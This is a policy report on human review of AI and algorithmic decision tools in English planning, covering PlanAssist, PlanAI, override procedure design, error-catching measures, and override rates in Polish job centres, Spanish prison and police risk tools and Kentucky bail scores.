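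A better test would be to give the same application to a second officer who cannot see PlanAssist's draft, and then compare her report with that draft. This would take up some of the time the council hoped to save, but only on a sample of cases.

### Fifteen councils and the aim of near-instant decisions

PlanAssist is entering a 12-month phase on live applications. OKDiario lists the 12 councils joining the original three: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups. If the trials go well, the government wants to offer the tool to every council in England before the end of 2027, though none will have to use it.

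In June, MHCLG had planned to add nine councils if the prototype showed clear benefits, while the press release said up to ten. The government evidently thought the results good enough to go further than either plan, and it may have better evidence than it has published. But a council deciding whether to volunteer has only the time saving and the share of unchanged reports to go on, and its head of planning cannot learn from either how often the tool is wrong.

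The partners also differ on how settled the national rollout is. MHCLG called it "potential" in June and said it would depend on the evidence. On 16 June, about six weeks after testing began, Maltby and Leow wrote that the tool "will be rolled out nationally from 2027". Announcing a date so early puts some pressure on the evaluation, because a disappointing result would mean breaking a public promise.

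The government aims to cut the average time for a householder application from eight weeks to four. Software can achieve only part of this. Councils must normally give neighbours 21 days to comment, and although officers can start work during that period, they cannot properly decide until it ends. To meet the target, councils would have to cut the time outside the comment period from five weeks to one, or by about 80%. That time includes any wait for a site visit, a consultee's reply or a senior officer's signature.

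MHCLG has a more ambitious long-term goal of "near instant processing for routine decisions". According to the same blog post, a human planning officer will always be involved. The two are compatible if "processing" means producing a draft within minutes of the application arriving, because the officer can read it the following week. If it means that the owner gets a decision almost at once, the officer would have only minutes to check the drawings, the policies and the neighbours' letters, and Parliament or ministers would have to change the rules on consultation. Edmonton achieved instant approval by limiting it to houses that meet fixed standards. England could do something similar by extending permitted development rights, without asking an officer to sign anything.

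Professional bodies have mostly been supportive, although several of their comments appeared in the government's own press release, which was unlikely to include criticism. The Planning Officers Society, which represents senior council planners, called Extract "game changing" but did not comment specifically on the tool that recommends decisions. ADEPT, an association of senior council officers responsible for planning and transport, welcomed digital tools in general terms. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles appeals, said that it was following the work closely and that its own guidance on AI supports human control and oversight, which it called a "golden rule".

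Architects have an interest in faster decisions. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, cited research in which 80% of practices had suffered significant delays because of planning backlogs, and more than 10% had abandoned projects entirely. He welcomed the experiment as long as architects and planners kept their "critical human oversight". Slow decisions by people also cause harm, and any comparison between a careful six-month review and a quick one should take that into account.

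The ministry acknowledges that planners and the public have concerns about AI in public services, but reports that planners testing the tool see it as good for job satisfaction because it gives them more time for meaningful work. That is plausible for experienced officers who have checked many loft conversions, but new planners often learn from these cases how to read a drawing and judge the effect on the house next door. The Municipal Association of Victoria's worry about planners losing their skills has some force here, since an officer who has rarely assessed an extension unaided will find it harder to tell when PlanAssist has got one wrong.

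The London Assembly's Planning and Regeneration Committee is continuing a separate investigation into AI in planning, according to the Assembly's November announcement, *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026). Five of the 15 PlanAssist councils are in London, so the committee is well placed to ask them for the missing figures. The questions have become more pressing since 31 October, when the National Scheme of Delegation took ordinary householder applications away from committees of councillors.

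### PlanAI and consultations on local plans

PlanAI, a different tool, summarises what people write when a council consults them on a new local plan. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the joint planning service for Cambridge and its surrounding district, developed it with the University of Liverpool. PlanAI makes no recommendation, and its summaries inform policy for a whole area instead of a decision on one house. Part of PlanAssist does similar work, condensing neighbours' letters, but the councils involved with PlanAI have been more open about what went wrong.

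In the first trial, PlanAI and a planner each worked through 320 submissions in parallel. Analysis time fell from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes, a reduction of nearly 99%, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). As with PlanAssist, the headline figure measures time, not whether the planner would have found an argument in the submissions that the tool left out.

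In 2026, five more authorities tried PlanAI: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. MHCLG reports efficiency gains of around 90%, but says some authorities needed two to three weeks to remove personal details, format the data and rerun the tool until the output was usable. The 16 minutes cover only one step in that process. Greenwich had three months to analyse 3,000 comments from 600 respondents and revise its plan, so the tool could still have been worth the preparation.

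Greenwich also found that PlanAI had matched some comments to the wrong policies, especially where policies overlapped. This can have the same effect as leaving a comment out, because if the tool files an objection to the loss of a playing field under transport, the planner revising the open-space policy may never read it. Some early reports on themes also failed to distinguish between issues that many people had raised and those that only a few had. A planner would want to know whether a complaint about flooding came from one house or the whole street, even though one good objection can outweigh a hundred weak ones.

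MHCLG describes the tool's output as "an impartial account of all responses", with no advice and no weighting of views. The first version of those reports shows why this is too generous. A summary that gives one paragraph to an issue raised by three people and one to an issue raised by 300 weights them equally, even if nobody intended it. The ministry's practical advice, that planners should treat the output as a first draft and allow time to check it, is sounder.

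Greater Cambridge gave respondents some control over AI summaries of their comments. It let them opt out, and about 5% did so in its most recent local plan consultation. Planners read those responses themselves. It also added a tool that summarises each comment as the respondent submits it and lets them correct the summary before it reaches the councils, as MHCLG's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) describes.

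Letting people correct the summaries of their comments would catch many omissions, because they know what they meant to say. In the earlier porch example, the neighbour who disputed the boundary would have noticed, if she read her summary, that it mentioned only noise and parking. A later report that combined forty summaries could still drop her point. The published descriptions of PlanAssist don't mention a correction step for people who object to an extension, although councils could show them the summary on the web page where they submit their comments.

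## How override procedures are designed

An officer can overrule a PlanAssist draft, but whether she does may depend on what her council requires when she disagrees with it. She might have to write an explanation, get a manager's approval or risk missing a deadline. These requirements make up the council's override policy. Without a written policy, the council still has one in practice, because the vendor's screen will make some responses easier than others.

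### The choices in an override policy

The council has to decide who may override the software. Allowing any case officer to do so lets the person who studied the drawings act on what she saw. If only a manager can, a junior officer must persuade a busier colleague, and she will probably try only when the mistake is glaring. A council may still want a second opinion, because an inexperienced officer can reject a correct measurement. To avoid favouring the software, the senior officer who signs decisions can review both acceptances and rejections. Requiring approval only for rejections also carries a legal risk in England. The 2026 Regulations forbid arrangements that limit the officer's discretion over the outcome, and a manager's veto over rejections arguably does that.

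Corrections take less work when an officer can make them early. Suppose the tool misreads a three-metre extension as five metres deep. If the officer can correct the figure before the tool drafts its report, the draft will use the right number. If she first sees the figure in a finished report, she has to rewrite several paragraphs, and she may persuade herself that the mistake is unimportant.

Some mistakes come from the data behind the tool, and officers need a way to report those too. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* describes how the Home Office replaced a border information system in October 2024. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected records in real time. Under the new one, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and staff had no dedicated way to report a mistake. In the first ten days they sent 87 requests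 to the old team, which could no longer help. The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. A wrong planning map rarely does as much harm as a wrongful detention, but a low number of reported errors at a council may likewise only mean that staff have no way to report them.

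The permitted grounds for an override should depend on the type of decision. Narrow grounds suit a rule-bound permit. The officer may correct a wrong measurement or a badly coded rule, but she cannot refuse a compliant house because she dislikes it. The same grounds would cause problems in a discretionary decision. An officer who accepts that an extension is five metres deep, one metre over the limit, but thinks the excess harmless would have no permitted ground for an override. She would have to accept the refusal or record her disagreement as a factual correction, and the vendor might then look for a measurement fault that did not exist.

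Deadlines can pressure officers to approve drafts because an override usually takes longer. An officer who rejects a draft two days before the eight-week limit may miss it. A council can reduce this pressure by producing drafts early and by not counting a late override against the officer. Minimum reading times, which disable the approval button for a period such as five minutes, are less useful because a hurried officer can do other work while waiting.

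The council also chooses what to log. If it logs only overrides, officers who disagree with the AI stand out, and there is no evidence of how the others reviewed their cases. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a tool on trial at four UK planning authorities that keeps a fuller record. Barber works for Arcus Global, whose planning software includes the tool. The tool suggests personal details to redact before documents are published, and an officer confirms each redaction. The log links the suggestions to the officer's selections and the final file, so an auditor can see which suggestions the officer accepted or rejected, but not what the tool missed. In a controlled test the tool found 92% of signatures, so an officer who relied only on its suggestions would have left the other 8% visible.

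### IPIC and the cost of disagreeing

The Home Office tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) shows how a policy can make rejecting a recommendation take more effort than accepting it. ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) includes the Home Office's own account of the tool. IPIC uses written rules to search immigration records and recommend which action staff should consider next. Managers can narrow the results, which are listed in order of priority. Staff accept or reject each recommendation. Accepting it does not carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

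Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that, according to the training materials, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from approving recommendations automatically.

Suppose a planning tool worked the same way and each rejection took 20 minutes to write up. If an officer had mild doubts about three recommendations in a week, rejecting them would take an hour that she could have used for other applications. She would probably still reject a recommendation that she knew was wrong. The extra work matters more when she could reasonably decide either way, and in discretionary planning those cases most need her judgement.

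The effect on applicants depends on what the tool recommends. In England, a decision notice must give full reasons for a refusal, but an approval needs reasons only for its conditions. If the tool recommends refusal, it has drafted those reasons for the officer. If it recommends approval and the officer wants to refuse, she must write the reasons herself and also explain why she rejected the recommendation. Councils approve about nine in ten householder applications, so the extra work would discourage refusals more often than approvals, which would disadvantage neighbours.

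Asking officials to explain rejections is reasonable because, without an explanation, nobody can tell whether the rule, the data or the official was at fault, and the rule may go on producing the same mistake. The difference in effort between accepting and rejecting may also be smaller than it looks, because an official who accepts an IPIC recommendation has to enter the action elsewhere. Neither the Home Office nor Privacy International says how long that takes. Still, if officials have to explain only their rejections, nobody has to show why an accepted recommendation was right.

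The Home Office told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. This does not fully answer Privacy International's concern, since officials without targets can still have too many cases. The ICO accepted that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool, but it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, not on how carefully staff reviewed the recommendations.

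Privacy International raised that question in a later complaint, made to the ICO in August 2025, about IPIC and a second Home Office algorithm used in immigration enforcement, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may be solely automated. Privacy International's account gives no outcome. Computer Weekly notes that the group had already won a complaint about the GPS tagging of asylum seekers.

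The Home Office still uses IPIC, according to an October 2026 report by the campaigners Open Rights Group. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* summarises The Guardian's coverage of the report. The Home Office replied that AI does not replace human decisions. The public evidence about the accept and reject rules dates from the 2024 disclosure, and the Home Office may have changed them since. Open Rights Group says in *New report* that officials routinely cite national security when they refuse or redact such information.

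IPIC recommends which immigration case to pursue, while PlanAssist recommends whether to grant planning permission, so the Home Office's rules are not evidence of how planners behave. The design problem is the same, but planning departments have less reason to keep their procedures secret. The ICO accepted that migrants might use details of IPIC to avoid enforcement. A homeowner cannot evade a height limit by learning that officers must explain why they rejected a recommendation, so a council could publish its override policy in full.

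### Alternatives to one-click acceptance

An override procedure can have the planning officer record her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation. For an extension, for example, she measures it on the drawings, then enters the figure and a provisional view of approve, refuse or unsure. The system locks her entry before showing her the recommendation. If the two agree, she continues. If they differ, she returns to the evidence and records either what changed her mind or why she kept her view. The council can then count how often officers changed their minds after seeing a recommendation, which it could not learn from a signed file.

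This procedure is easy to cheat. An officer who always enters "approve" will usually be right, so her measurement is more informative than her provisional view. The tool must also hide its own figures until she has entered hers, or she may copy them.

Another option is to require written reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for overriding it. English councils could build on the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014, which require officers to record their reasons when they grant a permission under delegated powers. An override policy could also require the officer to record which evidence she found decisive, whether or not she agreed with the tool. She might paste in "I agree with the assessment" every time, but that would be harder if the form required something the draft did not contain, such as her own measurement and the number of the drawing she took it from.

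Requiring a reason for every small suggestion, whether it is accepted or overridden, would be excessive. In their controlled test, Malmqvist and Barber found that the median time to process a document fell from 65 seconds to 35 with the tool. If each reason took a minute to write, requiring one per document would take twice the time the tool saved. It makes more sense to require one reason per application, for accepting or overriding the recommendation.

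A council can also have officers reassess a random sample of cases without the tool. The system selects the sample after the first officer has reached a decision but before the notice goes out. A second officer receives the form, drawings and letters, but not the tool's draft or the first officer's report. She records the main facts and the outcome she would choose. A senior planner compares the two assessments, and the team corrects any mistake before sending the notice. Some disagreements will not involve a mistake, because two careful planners can judge the same extension differently.

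The Home Office's checks are narrower. It told the ICO that it checks a random sample of data from an IPIC feature or rule each year. It also uses AI to summarise asylum cases, and Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The experts found a higher error rate than in the pilot, which is a good reason to keep sampling after a tool goes live.

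The number of cases checked matters more than the percentage. If a council decides 2,000 householder applications a year and checks 0.3% of them, it checks six. Suppose 4% of its decisions rest on a serious mistake and the second officer always notices these mistakes. After six checks, there is about a 78% chance that the officer would have found none. After a hundred, the officer would have found about four on average, and the chance of having found none would be less than 2%.

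Sampling shows how often mistakes get through, but it can't show whether a low number is due to an accurate tool or careful officers. Inserting known errors tests the officers directly. Airports do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary luggage. In planning, a senior officer could copy a closed application, change one thing in the tool's output, such as the depth of the extension or the summary of a neighbour's letter, and put the copy in an officer's queue. After she finishes, the system shows her the error and records whether she corrected it. The results give the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct. The inserted errors should include omissions as well as wrong figures, because an officer may be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

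The test copies must never reach the public register or the system that issues notices. Swale's accidental publication of five dummy decisions shows how much trouble a test can cause. Staff should also know that the tests exist and that managers will not use them for discipline. Otherwise, officers may spend their time looking for the fake case. The section "Whether officials catch the tool's mistakes" covers evidence on how well such designs work.

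Finally, a council can list cases that always go to a person. For software that issues permits, these are any cases outside the fixed rules. For decision support, where a person already signs every decision, the listing has to mean that the officer assesses the case without a recommendation. The list needs care. MAV says some Victorian applications that are exempt from public notice may appear to meet objective criteria, but small variations often require judgement. It advises giving planners a clear way to review unusual cases and regularly auditing exemption decisions.

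A list of cases that must go to a planner works only if those cases are identified. If the map omits a conservation area, a rule that sends conservation areas to a planner will not apply. Councils can partly solve this by letting people, as well as data, trigger the rule. For example, an objector could tick a box to say that the drawings show the boundary in the wrong place, and the application would go to an officer without the tool's recommendation.

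### What published rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act has the most detailed general requirements for human oversight. A high-risk system must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but this year's amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

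Article 14 of the EU AI Act will not bind departments that use ordinary zoning tools, but it is still a useful checklist. A tool could arguably meet the article's override requirement even if rejecting a draft takes much longer than accepting it. An officer who must write 300 words to reject a draft can still override it, but it is less clear that she can oversee the tool "effectively", as the article also requires.

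Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists or replaces federal officials. Departments complete a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels. Effects are brief and reversible at level I, moderate and likely to be reversible at level II, high and difficult to reverse at level III, and very high and irreversible at level IV. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

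The directive applies to the federal government, not cities, so it does not bind Edmonton. But its focus on reversibility would raise an awkward question about Edmonton's system, which automates only approvals. Once building has started, an approval is harder to reverse than a refusal.

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It treats AI as high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems, train the staff who use them, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any noncompliant system unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum does not bind American zoning boards, because they are not federal agencies. Even if it did, it would cover a permit-recommendation tool only if officers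 relied on it heavily, which is as difficult to prove as it is under the EU's SCHUFA ruling.

Municipal policies are usually broader and shorter. Seattle's 2023 policy on generative AI, for example, required an employee to review generated work before the city used it. This requirement covers the city's planners but doesn't specify how much the reviewer has to check. MAV is more specific about planning. Besides the uses already mentioned, it advises against using software to replace mediation meetings or to do the final quality check on reports. This advice is addressed to vendors, however, and councils do not have to follow it.

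| Rule | What it asks of human review | Does it bind a local planning authority? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Not for ordinary zoning tools |
| Canada's directive | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | No, it binds federal departments |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight, training and appeals for high-impact AI | No, it binds federal agencies |
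| Seattle's 2023 policy | An employee reviews generated work before use | In Seattle only |
| MAV's list | People keep judgement, mediation and final checks | No |
| UK data protection law | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards if there is none | Yes, for significant decisions about individuals that use personal data |
| England's 2014 Regulations | The officer records reasons for granting permission | Yes |

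An English council has binding duties on giving reasons and handling personal data, and legal limits on delegating decisions and fettering its discretion. No detailed rules cover how to accept or reject AI outputs, so the council has to write its own.

### A model procedure for a householder application

The following procedure is for a tool that drafts a report and recommends a decision. Most of the checking happens before the officer sees the recommendation.

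1. The case officer opens the drawings, checks the site boundary and measures whatever matters most, such as the depth of an extension. She enters the measurement and a provisional view, and the system locks them.
2. The system checks whether the site has heritage controls, a map layer has no data, or an objector disputes a fact. In any of these cases, the officer assesses the application without a recommendation.
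3. For other cases, the system shows the draft and its sources. It lists every letter separately and marks each map layer "applies", "clear" or "no data". The officer reads the original letters.
4. She accepts, changes or rejects the draft. Whichever she chooses, she completes the same short form, which asks for the decisive evidence and anything that changed her provisional view. If she rejects the draft, she also marks the cause as a wrong fact, a wrong rule, an omission or a different judgement.
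5. The senior officer who signs decisions sees the provisional view, the draft and the final report. Rejecting the draft needs no extra approval. If nobody acts, no notice goes out and the system alerts a manager.
6. Before the notices go out, a second officer assesses a random 5% of cases without the tool.
7. Each year, officers also review 40 altered copies of closed applications in a separate test system.
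8. The log keeps the tool's version, its original output, the officer's entries and the final decision. Every quarter, the council publishes the number of overrides by cause, the errors found in the sample and the catch rate.

The officer time required depends on the size of the council. The four authorities in Malmqvist and Barber receive between 2,000 and 6,000 applications a year. Householder applications make up about half of decisions in England, so a council in the middle of that range could plausibly have 2,000 householder applications a year. The times below are assumptions. They cover only work beyond reading and signing a draft, and exclude site visits and reading neighbours' letters, which officers should do anyway.

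| Extra work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement and provisional view | 6 minutes on all 2,000 cases | 200 |
| The short form | 2 minutes on all 2,000 cases | 67 |
| Assessment without a recommendation | 45 extra minutes on 200 cases | 150 |
| Random sample | 90 minutes on 100 cases | 150 |
| Altered copies | 45 minutes on 40 cases, including preparation | 30 |
| Quarterly review and publication | 10 hours each quarter | 40 |
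| Total | About 19 minutes per application | 637 |

If a planner has 1,500 working hours a year for casework, the procedure would take a little over 40% of one planner's time. Suppose an assessment takes three hours without the tool. A saving of 58%, the figure announced for PlanAssist, would be about 104 minutes per application, and the procedure would use less than a fifth of that. If the true saving were 30%, or 54 minutes, the procedure would use more than a third. The comparison would be worse still if part of the saving came from officers no longer measuring the drawings, because the procedure makes them resume measuring.

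A council that does not have the staff time for all of this could ask officers for the provisional view in only half of its cases, chosen at random. This would save 100 hours, and the council would still learn how often officers change their minds. Cutting the 5% random sample is riskier, especially for a small council. With 400 householder applications a year, the sample is only 20 cases, so a council of that size should set a minimum number of checks or share the work with neighbouring councils.

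## How often officials depart from the output, and what the rate shows

A council that logs how its officers respond to a tool can calculate an override rate, the share of cases in which the final decision departs from the output. Planning authorities have published almost no such figures. The closest is that officers approved 70% of PlanAssist reports unchanged, but this does not separate small edits from reversals among the rest. Other public bodies have longer records. Polish job counsellors departed from their software's output in fewer than one case in a hundred, while the typical judge in Kentucky did so in more than half. Neither rate is enough on its own to tell whether the officials checked the output properly.

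### Four measures of a check

To judge how well officers' review catches errors, a council needs to know how many of the tool's outputs were wrong as well as how many officers reversed. If officers also record their own view before they see the output, the council can measure how readily they abandon that view afterwards.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Outputs reversed ÷ all outputs |
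| Catch rate | Wrong outputs corrected ÷ all wrong outputs |
| Wrongful override rate | Correct outputs reversed ÷ all correct outputs |
| Switch rate | Recorded views abandoned after seeing a contrary output ÷ all recorded views that the output contradicted |

Suppose a tool recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 rule-bound cases, so each case has one right answer. The tool is wrong in 50 of them, and two officers each review all 1,000.

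| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reversed | 60 | 45 |
| Override rate | 6% | 4.5% |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 20% | 80% |
| Correct outputs reversed | 50 of 950 | 5 of 950 |
| Wrongful override rate | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Errors left after review | 40 + 50 = 90 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Officer B overrides the tool less often than Officer A but is a much better check on it. Officer A missed 40 of the tool's errors and added 50 of her own, so the council would have made fewer mistakes by issuing every output without review. Her higher override rate would still make her look more independent in a quarterly report.

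The measures are connected by a simple equation:

Override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are correct × wrongful override rate)

For Officer B, 5% × 80% gives 4%, and 95% × 0.5% adds about half a percentage point, for an override rate of about 4.5%. Many other combinations give the same total. An officer who missed every error and reversed 45 sound outputs would also have an override rate of 4.5%.

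A very low rate is more informative, because officers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they override. The share of errors they catch can therefore be no higher than the override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If officers override 1% of outputs from a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, they catch at most a fifth of its errors, even if every override is right. A council that knows its tool's error rate can use this limit to show that a check is failing, but no override rate, high or low, can show that a check works.

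All this assumes that someone can establish the right answer. In a discretionary decision, that is possible for the facts, such as the depth of an extension or the contents of a neighbour's letter, but two careful officers may lawfully disagree about the outcome. The switch rate is useful here because it does not depend on a right answer. Suppose an officer's provisional view differs from the recommendation in 40 of 400 cases, and she switches to the recommendation in 30 of those 40, a switch rate of 75%. She may have been deferring to the tool, or the draft may have helped her as intended, for example by citing a policy she had forgotten. The council can learn more by measuring her switch rate on altered copies of old applications, where it knows that the output is wrong. If she switches just as often on those, she is not distinguishing good advice from bad.

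Researchers already use a version of this measure. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, showed some of them an algorithm's estimate, and tracked how they revised their predictions. As far as published accounts show, the public bodies described below kept no such before-and-after record, so their figures are mostly different kinds of override rate.

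### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help they could apply for. The program took the answers to eight questions from existing records, and a counsellor filled in 16 more during an interview. The program then assigned a profile, which the counsellor could change. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, lost access to almost all the regular programmes.

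Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Their later paper, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), puts corrections at below 4%. Both figures are low, and the difference between them may reflect the periods or offices covered.

Counsellors knew they could change a profile, and nearly half of them (49.3%) had done so at least once. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so at a rate of 0.58% she would have changed one or two of their profiles.

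Counsellors had several reasons not to change more profiles. They had to type a justification for each change, and the software warned that it recorded every one. The ministry could inspect these changes. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, and that they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail. The average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per required question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

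Counsellors accepted the profiles even though, in an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. A low override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a council's planners trust their software.

The 0.58% also leaves out some of the counsellors' influence. The program worked from the answers they ticked, and choosing those answers often required interpretation. Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 listed obstacles to finding work. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, while others chose a health restriction or a lack of job-seeking skills. These choices could change the score. A counsellor who shaped the result in this way and then accepted it was logged as having agreed with it.

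A planning log could have the same gap. An officer who corrects a misread depth before the tool drafts its report will probably accept the recommendation that follows. The log would then show no override, although she changed the outcome. A council that wants to encourage early corrections should count them separately, so that the officers who make them don't look passive.

Nobody can work out a catch rate for Poland, because there was no agreed correct profile for each person. Internal ministry documents show that officials tuned the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. They later changed the targets to 70% and 15%, and estimated that this would reclassify more than a tenth of the unemployed. By that estimate, the change to the formula moved far more people than the counsellors' overrides did. Similarly, if a council changed how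 its software measures height, that could alter far more results than its officials' overrides do.

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, studied the system in 2015 using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal the profiles, which the system lacked. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on the narrower ground that parliament, not a minister, should have specified the personal data used for profiling. The government abolished profiling in June 2019. By then it had become routine, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

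*How Context Matters*, a later paper on the Polish counsellors published in July 2025, criticises earlier work for focusing on the mental limits that lead people to rely too much on software. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all shaped whether counsellors intervened.

Planning departments share some of these conditions, especially the heavy caseloads and the temptation to demand reasons only for overrides. But counsellors had no way to measure "employment potential", whereas planning officers can measure a drawing with a scale rule. Refused applicants in England can also appeal, which gives officers a reason to check a refusal before they sign it. The Polish rate is good evidence of what happens when disagreeing is harder than agreeing and checking is rushed, but it would be a poor forecast of how often English planners will override PlanAssist.

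### Prisons in Catalonia and police in Spain

A figure of 95% agreement has circulated for two Spanish systems, and it is weaker than it looks in both.

RisCanvi estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, break the terms of a temporary release, harm themselves or attack others inside. Prison staff enter an assessment of each inmate every six months, and the program returns a risk level that officials use in decisions about parole and temporary release. About 100 of the 750 people who work with the tool daily are "validators", who decide whether the level fits the evidence their colleagues entered. Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan justice department, said the algorithm's result matched the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The figure is an estimate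 from an interview, with no stated period or number of cases.

*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm by the Spanish data company Dribia, helps test what 95% agreement would mean. Dribia examined the algorithm using the justice department's records. On the full version of the assessment, which has 43 risk factors, the tool gave a high-risk rating to only 28% of the people who later committed another violent offence, and to 10% of those who did not.

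Suppose that 100 of 1,000 released prisoners reoffend violently. At Dribia's rates, the tool would miss 72 of them and wrongly rate about 89 others as high risk, making 161 errors. If validators departed from the tool in 50 cases and were right every time, they would catch 31% of the errors.

The comparison is partly unfair to the validators, because a forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong. An inmate can show every sign of low risk and attack someone a year later, and no reviewer could have known. When the software measures an extension incorrectly, the measurement is already wrong when the officer sees it, so she has a much better chance of catching the error and less of an excuse for missing it. Castillo Ocaranza, who has researched the risk tool, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than they tend to be. If experts working alone would be stricter,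 their near-total agreement with the tool suggests that some of them change their minds when they see the tool's risk level, though nobody can be sure without a record of their first view.

Published figures on RisCanvi also show how easily denominators can be confused. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reports from an official study that 42.7% of prisoners rated medium or high risk did not reoffend violently. AlgorithmWatch, apparently using the same study, reports that 57% of prisoners who did not reoffend had been rated low risk. The remaining 43% nearly matches the Eticas figure, but it is a share of the prisoners who did not reoffend rather than of those rated medium or high risk. An outside researcher calculated from the data in AlgorithmWatch's account that more than four in five warnings were false alarms. One of the accounts has probably swapped the denominators, which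 leaves it unclear whether most of the tool's warnings were right. The data are also old. One of the tool's creators told Euronews (2024) that it began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016, which he believes has reduced false alarms.

An override rate also covers only the cases that have an output. Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). Either staff had never done one or its six months had run out. Even perfect validators would have made no difference to those cases. In planning, a log of accepted and rejected recommendations will similarly omit an application that software returned as incomplete or a mine that no map layer records.

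The other system, VioGén, covers women who report domestic violence to the police in Spain. Officers ask the victim a series of questions and enter her answers, and the program scores her risk from none to extreme. The score determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers discreetly check on her from time to time, and at the highest they may guard her house.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* traces that figure to a 2014 study, now 12 years old. According to audit findings reproduced by the AI Incident Database, officers raised the risk in the other 5% of cases, and did so less often when they felt overworked. The auditors warned that their interviewees were not a representative sample, so the effect of workload is worth investigating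 but has not been reliably measured.

In accounts of VioGén, officers change a score by raising it, which commits the police to more work. The 5% consists entirely of such increases, so it gives no information about scores that were too high. A planning department could create a similar imbalance without meaning to. If officers can easily turn a recommended refusal into a request for amended plans, but need a manager's approval to refuse what the tool would approve, most overrides will be of recommended refusals. The council should then calculate separate catch rates for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, because an average could hide that officers almost never catch one of them.

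Outsiders could not check Spain's 95% figure. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had released no comprehensive data on how well VioGén worked and had refused to allow an outside audit of the algorithm. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, so the 95% describes the system as it was before that announcement.

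In both systems, as in planning, a busy official confirms a category on which other people's safety or comfort depends. The stakes are much higher for a police officer, who may contribute to a death by leaving a score too low, than for someone checking a loft conversion. If the 95% is roughly right, high stakes alone do not produce frequent overrides.

### Kentucky's judges

Judges in Kentucky departed from their software's output so often that reformers complained. The state has used scores to assess defendants before trial since 1976. Under the version in force from March 2011 to July 2013, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011 a new law attached a recommendation to the score. Judges were to release low- and moderate-risk defendants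 without money bail unless they had a reason to do otherwise.

The share of these defendants who were free before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. The median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

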